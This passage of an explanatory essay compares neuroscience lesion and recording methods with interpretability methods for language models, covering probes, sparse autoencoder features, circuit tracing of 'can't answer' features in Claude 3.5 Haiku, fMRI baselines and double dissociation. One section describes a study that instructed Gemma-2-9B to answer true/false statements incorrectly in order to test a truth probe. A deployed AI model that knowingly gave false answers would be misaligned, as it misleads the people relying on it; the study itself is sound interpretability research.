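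They also suspect that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz's display gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the classic moving dots, but they ran only two experiments with them.

It is harder to determine what LIP contributes. Silencing it made Jeurissen's monkeys favour one side but didn't consistently make them less sensitive to the evidence. Katz's monkeys also favoured one side when they could look wherever they liked and had no evidence to weigh. The bias could therefore be a mild form of spatial neglect and have little to do with judging motion. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both targets, so silencing one side should mainly cause a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence. Because both accounts predict the result, silencing LIP in both hemispheres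 would be a better test. The six sessions in which Katz's team put both targets on the affected side come closest and showed no clear effect, though again with the smaller injections.

Zhou and Freedman (2019) offer another explanation in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*. They argue that Katz and colleagues had tested LIP's role in deciding where to look but not its role in evaluating what the monkey sees. In Zhou and Freedman's experiment, monkeys reported the direction of moving dots by looking at a target of a particular colour. Silencing LIP impaired these decisions until the drug wore off, according to the University of Chicago's *Study examines role of posterior parietal cortex in recognizing and categorizing images*. Katz and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the motion in the affected part of the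 visual field. But the position of the motion can't be the whole explanation, since Jeurissen's team also kept the moving dots on the unaffected side and still found a bias.

Newer recordings add detail but don't resolve the dispute. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) recorded 3,566 LIP neurons while monkeys made one eye movement to report that they had decided and a later one to report what they had decided. Largely separate groups of neurons predicted the two reports, and fluctuations in the "what" signal predicted later fluctuations in the "when" signal. They interpret this as a single decision that LIP converts into two actions. This pattern is much richer than a choice probability, but LIP could also show it if it were receiving copies of a decision made elsewhere. The silencing experiments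 make it likely that LIP contributes to some visual decisions, at least for a while, but they leave open whether it accumulates the evidence, which the recordings had seemed to show.

Other areas may also track an outcome without being needed for it. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. They found activity related to the coming movement in almost every area, so finding it in a particular area does little to show whether the movement depends on that area.

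### Probes and unused information

Researchers who study artificial networks often look for information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about which words are nouns, they run the network on many labelled words and store the layer's activations, h, for each one. They then fit a list of weights, w, and an offset, b, so that

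w·h + b

is positive for nouns and negative for other words. If the probe also classifies new words correctly, the information is decodable from that layer.

A component can track a property perfectly even if the network makes no use of it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, each 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and the next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0. A probe can read either number perfectly, but removing the second changes nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may pick up something that is merely correlated with the property, as a word's frequency is with its part of speech, and that a sufficiently flexible probe may even find patterns in noise.

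A probe can also score well by memorising words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. If a probe scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its 95% would be weak evidence that the network represents grammar. If it scored only 60% on random labels, the evidence would be much stronger. Even then, the control task would not show whether the network uses the information.

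Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed that question in 2021 with amnesic probing. They used a probe to find the direction that carries a property, removed that direction from the activations and measured how the network's predictions changed. If w has a length of 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Now w·h′ is 0 for every input, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably indicate how much the network's predictions depended on that property. Such a removal has to be complete, because other directions may carry the same information, and selective, because the removed direction may also carry other information.

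In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported a similar mismatch for individual units. Some units in image-recognition networks respond strongly to one class of image and hardly at all to others, which makes them look important and easy to interpret. The team found that ablating these highly selective units harmed the network's performance no more than ablating unselective ones, which can help to distinguish between classes even though they respond to many of them.

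*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an extreme example from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe for a vision-related distinction was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. Information that one layer adds to the residual stream can remain readable in later layers, so a probe can succeed at many layers. A simpler probe, which read only the direction used for the intervention, narrowed the candidates to roughly the first half of the network but could not single out layer 5.

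### Does a model use what a truth probe reads?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. If fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ its direction, the probe's reading is approximately

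w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The team ranked the 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe (the size of w·dᵢ), and again by how much a small change in each feature shifted the model's margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

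The shared features had an advantage because the team had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed when the team ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1%. Alignment with the probe was therefore only weakly informative.

The alignment score was part of the problem, because even a perfectly aligned feature adds nothing to the probe's reading if it is inactive. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their alignment and activation together, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 best-aligned features. They used no information about the model's answers to choose these features, so better evidence from covariation did produce better candidates. The results come from one model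 and one main probe.

Removing the shared features also did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The features had made the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that answer was correct.

### What switches a feature on and what it does

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it most strongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this text is often a poor guide to how the feature affects the output. For each feature, they used the model's weights to list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would favour if it acted directly on the output. Their input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral words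 "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the listed tokens became.

Among 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had little effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Filtering out features with low output scores made steering (pushing a model's text towards a chosen concept) two to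 three times as effective.

A model may need a feature even if the feature has a low output score. The "primary" feature may be useful to later components that predict "school", even though amplifying it doesn't make the model write "primary". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also distinguishes between the tokens that activate a feature, the tokens it promotes and its effects on attention. A feature can change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how much later tokens attend to that position. It can therefore have a precise role without corresponding to any recognisable word. Its effect can also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

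How often a feature activates is no better as a general guide to its importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares activation frequency with estimates of causal importance in 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. The overall rank correlation was 0.24, but one type accounted for all of it. In the other three types the correlation was negative, so features that activated rarely were more likely to be important. The type with the positive correlation keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, which ties how often a feature activates to how strongly it activates. The importance estimate is also sensitive to activation strength, so the positive correlation may come partly from the method.

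Attention weights, which show how strongly a head draws on each earlier token, can mislead in a similar way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Prepositions mattered in the model OPT-1.3B, where replacing nearby ones usually harmed predictions more than replacing the same number of other words. But increasing attention to all three kinds of token by 16% to 24% had a mixed effect in OPT-1.3B, no effect in two other models and a possibly harmful effect in a fourth. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart, while the tests that showed no effect involved longer distances, so the intervention may have been weaker than intended at those distances.

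### What covariation is good for

Covariation is a quick way to find candidates for an intervention. Researchers can record thousands of components at once, but testing each one, let alone each combination, takes much longer. In the truth-probe experiment, the 100 features best aligned with the probe included about 20 times as many of the model's 100 most sensitive features as chance would predict.

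Sometimes a component that tracks an outcome also contributes to it. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed recordings and silencing experiments from 54 mice that had to accumulate evidence. Activity in frontal areas carried more information about the mice's choices when they were paying attention to the task than when they were favouring one side. Silencing also had its most prominent effects in frontal areas while the mice were attentive.

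Covariation can also rule out some hypotheses. If a component's activity is the same whether a model is about to answer "Paris" or "Berlin", the component doesn't determine which answer the model gives, although it may still supply a constant signal that the model needs. It is harder to show that a component carries no information about the answer than to show that its average activity doesn't change. A simple probe may miss information that is present because the information is in a form the probe can't detect, or because the researcher recorded too few neurons.

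A component doesn't need to cause an outcome to predict it. A householder can use the boiler's lamp to check whether the heating is on, and a researcher can use LIP recordings to predict which way a monkey will look, whether or not silencing LIP would change where it looks. The prediction remains reliable only while the conditions behind the correlation stay the same. Tiwari and colleagues mention earlier work in which highly accurate probes had relied on the format of a task. Such a probe could fail on the same questions in a different format.

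## Can a component be needed although it never activates?

A component whose output is zero on every input, whatever state the rest of the system is in, can't be needed. Ablating it would replace each zero with another zero, so every later calculation would give the same result as before. (This assumes that the component affects the rest of the system only through its output. That holds in an artificial network, but a silent patch of brain may also contain nerve fibres that connect other areas.)

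In practice, nobody observes a system on every input and in every state. Researchers who call a component inactive usually mean something weaker than that it never activates, and the behaviour could still depend on the component even if they are right.

| What "never activates" means | How the behaviour can still depend on the component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is silent on every input tested | An untested input requires it | A boiler's overheat cut-out in a normal winter |
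| It is silent whenever the behaviour occurs | The behaviour requires its silence | "Can't answer" features while a language model is answering |
| It appears silent in the measurements | The measure misses its activity | The hippocampus, in a scan that compares memorising with rest |
| It is silent while the other components work | It takes over when they fail | An attention head that responds only after an ablation |

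The "can't answer" features are a special case. The answer depends on their being off, but removing them would not harm it.

### A cut-out that never trips

Suppose a boiler fires if the thermostat calls for heat (A) and the overheat cut-out (V) is off:

boiler fires = A and not V

The cut-out overrides the thermostat and stops the boiler if the water gets too hot, which happens only on the rare days when the pump jams. The table shows the results three experiments would give when the thermostat is calling for heat.

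| Experiment | Ordinary inputs (V stays off) | Rare inputs (V switches on) |
|---|---|---|
| Record V | V is off and the boiler fires | V is on and the boiler stops |
| Delete V | The boiler fires, as before | The boiler keeps firing and overheats |
| Force V on | The boiler stops | The boiler stops, as before |

On ordinary days the cut-out is off, so only forcing it on reveals what it does. When the pump jams, the cut-out is already on, and only deleting it changes anything. Recordings from both kinds of day would show that the boiler never fires while the cut-out is on. They wouldn't establish that the cut-out stops the boiler, because a warning lamp that lit up whenever the water overheated would show the same pattern without stopping anything.

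Forcing V on shows that V can stop the boiler. Deleting V while the water is overheating shows that V normally stops it, provided there is no second cut-out that does the same job. V is necessary for shutting the boiler down when the water overheats, but neither experiment shows that it is necessary for firing, which only requires V to be off.

An engineer who has never seen V trip can estimate how rare its trigger must be. If a share p of all inputs trigger V, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs all miss it is

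(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a component activates on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent on all n randomly sampled inputs is about 5% when p is 3/n. A component that stays silent on 1,000 random inputs could still be active on 0.3% of inputs, or 3,000 in every million. The estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If a component stays silent on 1,000 English sentences, it could still activate often on French ones.

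### Bananas and duckbills

A useful banana feature has to activate for bananas and stay off for duckbills, which look rather similar. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied how image-recognition networks keep features off. In many of these networks, a unit adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative:

activation = max(0, excitation − inhibition)

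Suppose that yellow curved shapes excite the banana feature by 5 and a duck's eyes inhibit it by 6.

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Activation | Activation without the inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Duckbill with eyes | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Eyes alone | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A recording of the feature looks the same for the last three images, but the inhibition makes a difference only for the duckbill, where it prevents a mistake.

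Researchers can study inhibition by finding the images that push a feature's total furthest below zero. Hamblin and colleagues doubted that such images explain much, because the network discards the size of a negative total, so −6 has the same effect as −1. The images were also hard to interpret. In an experiment, people shown the images that most excited a feature could learn to predict which images most inhibited it, but only in the network's first layer.

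The team therefore looked for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. They estimated how much each unit in an earlier layer contributed to the feature's total by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient. They added up the positive and negative contributions separately. For a curve detector in the network InceptionV1, some tense images contained one curve that excited the detector and another curve elsewhere that inhibited it.

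But a tense image doesn't always reveal a meaningful veto. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap. An unrelated feature may then excite a unit by accident, and a negative weight may exist only to cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks trained to output the absolute values of six numbers, which requires 12 hidden units to do exactly. In a network with 12, each number affected only its own output, but in networks with fewer, a number could also excite and inhibit unrelated outputs, which is the same pattern that a tense image produces.

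### Why a language model invents an answer

To explain why a language model invented an answer, we may have to point to a feature that was off. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

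The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. The model therefore declines by default. Jordan's name activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features until they were weaker or completely inactive. In simplified form:

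"can't answer" is on = conversation and not "known answer"

model names a sport = a sport is available and not "can't answer"

Unlike the boiler's cut-out, this veto is on unless something turns it off. When the "can't answer" features are inactive, something is suppressing them, and a researcher can look for that cause and change it.

When the team boosted the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word that suggested doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

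They then asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active. The team suspected that the model recognised Karpathy's name without knowing any of his papers, and that this recognition was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. When they strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

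These experiments support the account, but the circuit is probably only part of the explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The team also generally had to push features far beyond their original activations to get an interesting effect, and changes that large might alter the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

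### Forcing a feature on at a realistic strength

Other researchers have tested this concern on similar features in smaller models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already reported features that distinguish names a model recognizes from names it doesn't, and that affect whether it declines to answer. The features came from a model without chat training but also influenced the chat version. The researchers suggested that chat training had put an existing mechanism to a new use.

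In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined two of these features in Gemma 2 2B. Boosting the unknown-name feature as strongly as in the original work raised the share of questions that the model declined from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at the name's last token to near the 95th percentile of its usual activations raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change. Setting it beyond any value observed in the unedited model raised the share by 12 points.

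They also paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined the questions about unknown names more often, by 27.7 percentage points. Che and Li copied each feature's value from one question into its partner and calculated

share transferred = change in how often the model declines / natural difference.

Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the questions about known names transferred 12% of the difference, or about 3.4 points. Copying the known-name feature's value transferred 5%. Neither effect was reliably different from zero. The same kind of test on a set of features for subject–verb agreement in another model transferred 95%, so the method can detect large effects.

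The result shows that forcing a component on can greatly exaggerate its normal role. In the boiler example, V is either on or off, so forcing it on gives it a value it sometimes takes anyway, whereas a feature's activation can be set to values it never normally takes. The result doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which concerns a different model and involves groups of features.

Che and Li also tested broader known–unknown directions, calculated from the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value for an unknown name transferred 89% of the natural difference, but removing that value from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7% of it. A system with two components that could each produce the behaviour alone would give similar results, because removing one would leave the other working. In Gemma, copying the value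 in transferred 27% and removing it eliminated 61%, so the direction mattered more than its ability to produce the behaviour would suggest. Later components may have compensated for some of the edits, in which case the smaller figures are underestimates.

A feature that detects unknown names can even make a model less likely to decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a language model that perfectly separated invented names, such as the country Norlandia, from real ones. This direction made the words that begin a refusal less likely and pushed the model towards inventing an answer.

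### How to look for features that are off

To trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network that imitates the model's MLPs with sparsely active features. They then drew attribution graphs, in which one feature's direct influence on another is

influence = activation of the source × weight of the connection.

These graphs show only active features. This keeps them manageable, since in the largest version an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active at each token. But it hides inactive features that would block an answer if they were active. When the model answers "Basketball", the "can't answer" feature is inactive and has no influence, so the graph omits both the feature and the negative connections that suppressed it. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters, but they then lose one of the method's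 main advantages, which is that it doesn't require a hypothesis in advance.

Looking at the weights across all prompts might seem to solve the problem, since a weight exists whether or not either feature is active. Unfortunately, millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some accidental connection. Many of these connections never matter, because the two features never occur together. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the source s and target t are active together:

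filtered weight = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two activations and E is the average over many tokens. If the source inhibits the target so effectively that they are never active on the same token, the product aₛaₜ is always zero, so the filtered weight is zero even if V is large and negative. An accidental connection between a feature for frisbees and one for tax law would also have a filtered weight of zero if the two subjects never came up together. The filter therefore removes the most effective inhibitory connections along with the accidental ones. A weaker inhibitory connection, which lowers the target's activation without eliminating it, can keep a nonzero weight.

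Ameisen and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to compare pairs of prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin, and to study every feature active on at least one of them. The team found the "can't answer" features this way. The method works well when researchers know which contrast to draw.

The other proposal, which would require less prior knowledge, is to look for features that are "one ablation away" from activating. Researchers would remove active features one at a time and see which silent features switch on. In the banana example, removing the inhibition from the eyes would reveal that the duckbill had been exciting the banana feature. But suppose the duck's feathers inhibited the feature by another 6. Its total would be 5 − 12 = −7, and removing either source of inhibition would still leave it at −1. Single removals would miss this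 feature because it is two ablations away, and they miss redundant components for the same reason.

Anthropic's original graphs also didn't show why an attention head attends to one token and not another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, including negative contributions. They had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects, so they looked for them by hand. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image generator and reports features that suppress others. Switching the generator from one concept to another required changing both the features for the current concept and those suppressing the alternative.

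Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, developed a score meant to separate features that an input doesn't drive from features that it drives but other features suppress. They found that restoring one suppressed feature rarely restored a model's refusal of a harmful request. They measured drive as a feature's total input, which already includes the suppression, so they may have underrated the most strongly suppressed features. They also considered only features that were active on some of the requests the model refused, so they would have missed any feature that stayed off throughout their sample.

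### Activity that a measure misses

A component may look inactive only because the researcher compared it with the wrong thing. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, usually relies on a comparison. Researchers scan people during a task and during a baseline condition, often rest, and subtract one from the other. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* calls this cognitive subtraction:

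activation = signal during the task − signal during the baseline

A region that is equally active in the two conditions being compared gets a value of zero. *When zero is not zero* (Stark and Squire, 2001) showed that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, was substantially more active during rest than during several other baseline conditions, so using rest as the baseline can hide its activity during a task. Suppose its signal is 10 while someone memorises pictures, 10 at rest and 7 during a simple number task. The activation for memorising is then 0 measured against rest and 3 measured against the number task. A researcher who saw only the comparison with rest might conclude that the region plays no part in memory, although H.M. could barely form new memories after losing much of it.

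The activation of 3 can also be misread. It came from a drop in the signal during the number task, since memorising left the signal at its resting level. *The left posterior angular gyrus is engaged by autobiographical recall not object-semantics* warns that a difference between two tasks may reflect greater activation in one task or greater deactivation in the other. Its remedy is to compare each task with rest as well.

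By contrast, *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* favours carefully chosen control tasks over rest, although rest is still a common baseline. People go on using language in their heads while they rest, which makes language areas harder to detect. For memory scans before epilepsy surgery, *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* adds that the baseline task should not activate the hippocampus. This clinical advice is compatible with the earlier advice if researchers scan both rest and a control task, because they could then see the three signals in the example above separately.

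Real activity can also fall below the statistical threshold. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which researchers scanned a few people 100 times each during a simple visual task. With the usual five to ten scans, the maps showed only small patches of activation, but the patches kept growing as the researchers included more scans. If the noise in each scan is independent, averaging n scans reduces it by a factor of √n, so an average of 100 scans has about 4.5 times less noise than an average of five. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (Schilling, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites such results as a sign that scans often miss real activity. But a widespread response is poor evidence that the task needs every area that responds.

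Averaging can hide activity even when there is no noise. If a neuron's firing rises by 4 when an animal looks left and falls by 4 when it looks right, the average change across the two directions is zero, even though the neuron's firing distinguishes them perfectly. A language-model feature with an activation of 50 on one token of a 1,000-token text and zero on the rest has an average activation of only 0.05, even though that token may determine the answer.

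### Parts that respond only after others fail

Some components are inactive because other components are performing their function. The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof was an idealised example. Kamath and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Certain attention heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally", partly because of features at "Sally" that mark the name of an aunt or uncle.

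When the team removed these features from the heads' attention calculations, the model gave other typical aunts' names. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many if they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had not attended to it begins to, but they have not yet studied this in detail. If they are right, a researcher who recorded only the intact model would see no attention to "Sally" in the later head, and would have to disable the earlier heads and record again to discover that head's role.

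## Does a component that is needed perform the function that is lost?

A component can be needed for a behaviour without performing it. The whole system produces the behaviour, and removing one part changes the conditions under which all the others work.

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory gives the example of a radio that howls when someone removes a part. The radio without that part is a different system, and that system howls, so the howl doesn't show that the part was a howl suppressor. Gregory had made this argument decades earlier, at a meeting on what people then called cybernetics, because he thought neurologists often made this mistake when interpreting symptoms.

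Suppose a radio's amplifier multiplies a signal by 50, and 1% of its output leaks back into its input. Each trip round this loop multiplies any stray noise by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so the noise dies away. A technician then removes a resistor that was limiting the amplification, which rises to 150. Each trip now multiplies the noise by 1.5, so after ten trips it has grown about 58-fold and the radio howls. The radio needed the resistor to stay quiet, but all the resistor did was limit the amplification. If there had been no leak, removing it would have made the radio louder but caused no howl.

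Stanley and Jaynes (1949) drew the kind of conclusion that Gregory had in mind. In *The Function of the Frontal Cortex*, they reviewed eight changes in the behaviour of monkeys that had lost the frontal cortex on both sides, and proposed that one function of the region is to inhibit actions. The removal alone can't show this, because a monkey might also lose restraint if the rest of its brain received different inputs. They may still have been right, since some brain circuits do inhibit others.

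Gregory accepted that a rough map of the brain, with vision in one place and planning in another, is broadly correct. He objected to inferring what each part does from what happens without it.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. This chip or a near-identical version of it ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so the voltage on every wire could be simulated. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

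| Effect of removing the transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 | 11% |

Some transistors were needed for only one game. These transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that a transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

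A general-purpose circuit can look specific to one game if the other games in the experiment happen not to use it. Suppose the chip has separate circuitry for three instructions, P, Q and R.

| Instruction | *Donkey Kong* | *Space Invaders* | *Pitfall* | A fourth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | uses it | uses it | uses it | uses it |
| Q | uses it | | | uses it |
| R | | | | uses it |

With three games, removing the circuitry for Q stops only *Donkey Kong*, and removing the circuitry for R seems harmless. Adding the fourth game changes both conclusions, although the chip is the same. Jonas and Kording expected their single-game results to generalise poorly for this reason. They thought they would learn more from lesions if the processor repeated one mathematical operation, but neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses just one process.

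They also held that researchers understand a part only when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. A list of the transistors that each game needs falls far short of that standard. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar complaint in 2002, which *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* retells. His biologists remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and note which ones buzz, whereas an engineer would trace the circuit. They end up with a diagram of boxes and arrows from which nobody could build a radio.

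A processor is in some ways a poor model of a brain. It is a general-purpose machine, and the program in memory distinguishes *Donkey Kong* from *Pitfall*, so we shouldn't expect its transistors to be specialised for either game. A brain has no comparable split between hardware and program, and some of its parts may well be specialised. Jonas and Kording grant that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, as well as noisier and more redundant, but they reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves identically every time, and an experimenter can reach every wire.

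Their reply successfully defends the logical point, because one clear counterexample shows that a selective deficit doesn't imply a specialised part. But it doesn't show how often that inference fails in brains. A lesion that abolishes one behaviour of a fly may well have hit a neuron devoted to that behaviour, and the chip example isn't evidence against this.

### What double dissociation adds

One selective deficit is weak evidence, so neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and another does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

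The reversal rules out the explanation that task 1 is just harder. Suppose task 1 needs 80 units of a resource and task 2 needs 40 units of the same resource. An injury that leaves 60 units abolishes task 1 and spares task 2, although nothing in the system is specific to task 1. But no injury to this resource could abolish task 2 and spare task 1. More generally, if performance on both tasks rises with a single resource, a patient who does better than another on task 1 must have more of the resource, and so can't do worse on task 2. A double dissociation therefore shows that the tasks depend on at least two things in different proportions.

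A double dissociation does not show that the brain has a separate module for each task, although many researchers have interpreted it that way. If disabling one transistor in the microprocessor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stopped only *Space Invaders*, the result would be a perfect double dissociation, even though the chip has no module for either game.

Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things and keep their knowledge of objects, while others show the reverse. The obvious explanation is that the brain stores the two categories separately. Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues suggested instead that it stores visual and functional information separately, as Asakawa and Kyoya (2013), in *Hopfield neural network model for explaining double dissociation in semantic memory impairment*, recount. People recognise animals mainly by how they look, and tools depend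 more on what they are for. Let v be the visual store and f the functional store, each equal to 1 when intact and 0 when damaged, and suppose

animal score = 3v + f

tool score = v + 3f.

If recognition requires a score of at least 2, damage to either store produces one half of the double dissociation.

| | Animal score | Tool score |
|---|---|---|
| Both stores intact | 4 | 4 |
| Visual store damaged | 1 (fails) | 3 |
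| Functional store damaged | 3 | 1 (fails) |

The visual and functional stores both contribute to knowledge of living things and objects, so neither is dedicated to one category. Martha Farah and James McClelland built an artificial neural network based on this idea in 1991. Damaging its visual units mainly impaired its performance on living things, and damaging its functional units mainly impaired its performance on objects.

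That network still had two distinct stores, though not the ones a neuropsychologist might have inferred. In 1993, David Plaut and Tim Shallice extended the reading network that Hinton and Shallice had damaged two years earlier, and obtained a double dissociation from parts that differed even less in what they handled. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the connections that turned a rough meaning into a precise one had the opposite effect. Every word went through both sets of connections. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites this body of work and suggests other ways a double dissociation could arise in people, including changes in which brain areas a patient recruits and side effects of compensation.

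The two halves of a double dissociation can follow damage to the same structure. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language areas. Patients who were bad at naming pictures also tended to be bad at repeating words, with a correlation of 0.73. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%. A separate route for naming might explain the patient who named well, but it would not easily explain why the two abilities usually decline together.

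A double dissociation can also seem to prove one theory when it only rules out a rival. Some patients have trouble with action concepts but not with movement, and others have the reverse. Several researchers have concluded from this that concepts must be abstract symbols, separate from the senses and from movement. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* objects that these cases refute only the crude view that an action concept is nothing more than motor processing. Refuting that view doesn't show that the brain uses abstract symbols.

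The absence of a double dissociation is no safer as a guide, because the researcher may have removed the wrong kind of unit. Suppose two neurons carry two independent quantities, A and B, in mixed form:

n₁ = A + B

n₂ = A − B

If two neurons carry n₁ = A + B and n₂ = A − B, the next layer can recover A as (n₁ + n₂)/2 and B as (n₁ − n₂)/2. Subtracting A from both neurons leaves B and −B, from which the next layer still recovers B exactly. Silencing either neuron instead spoils both quantities, which makes the system seem to have no specialised parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports this pattern in networks trained on several cognitive tasks. The individual units showed no specialisation, but removing particular combinations of their activity produced strong double dissociations.

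### Circuits that every task needs

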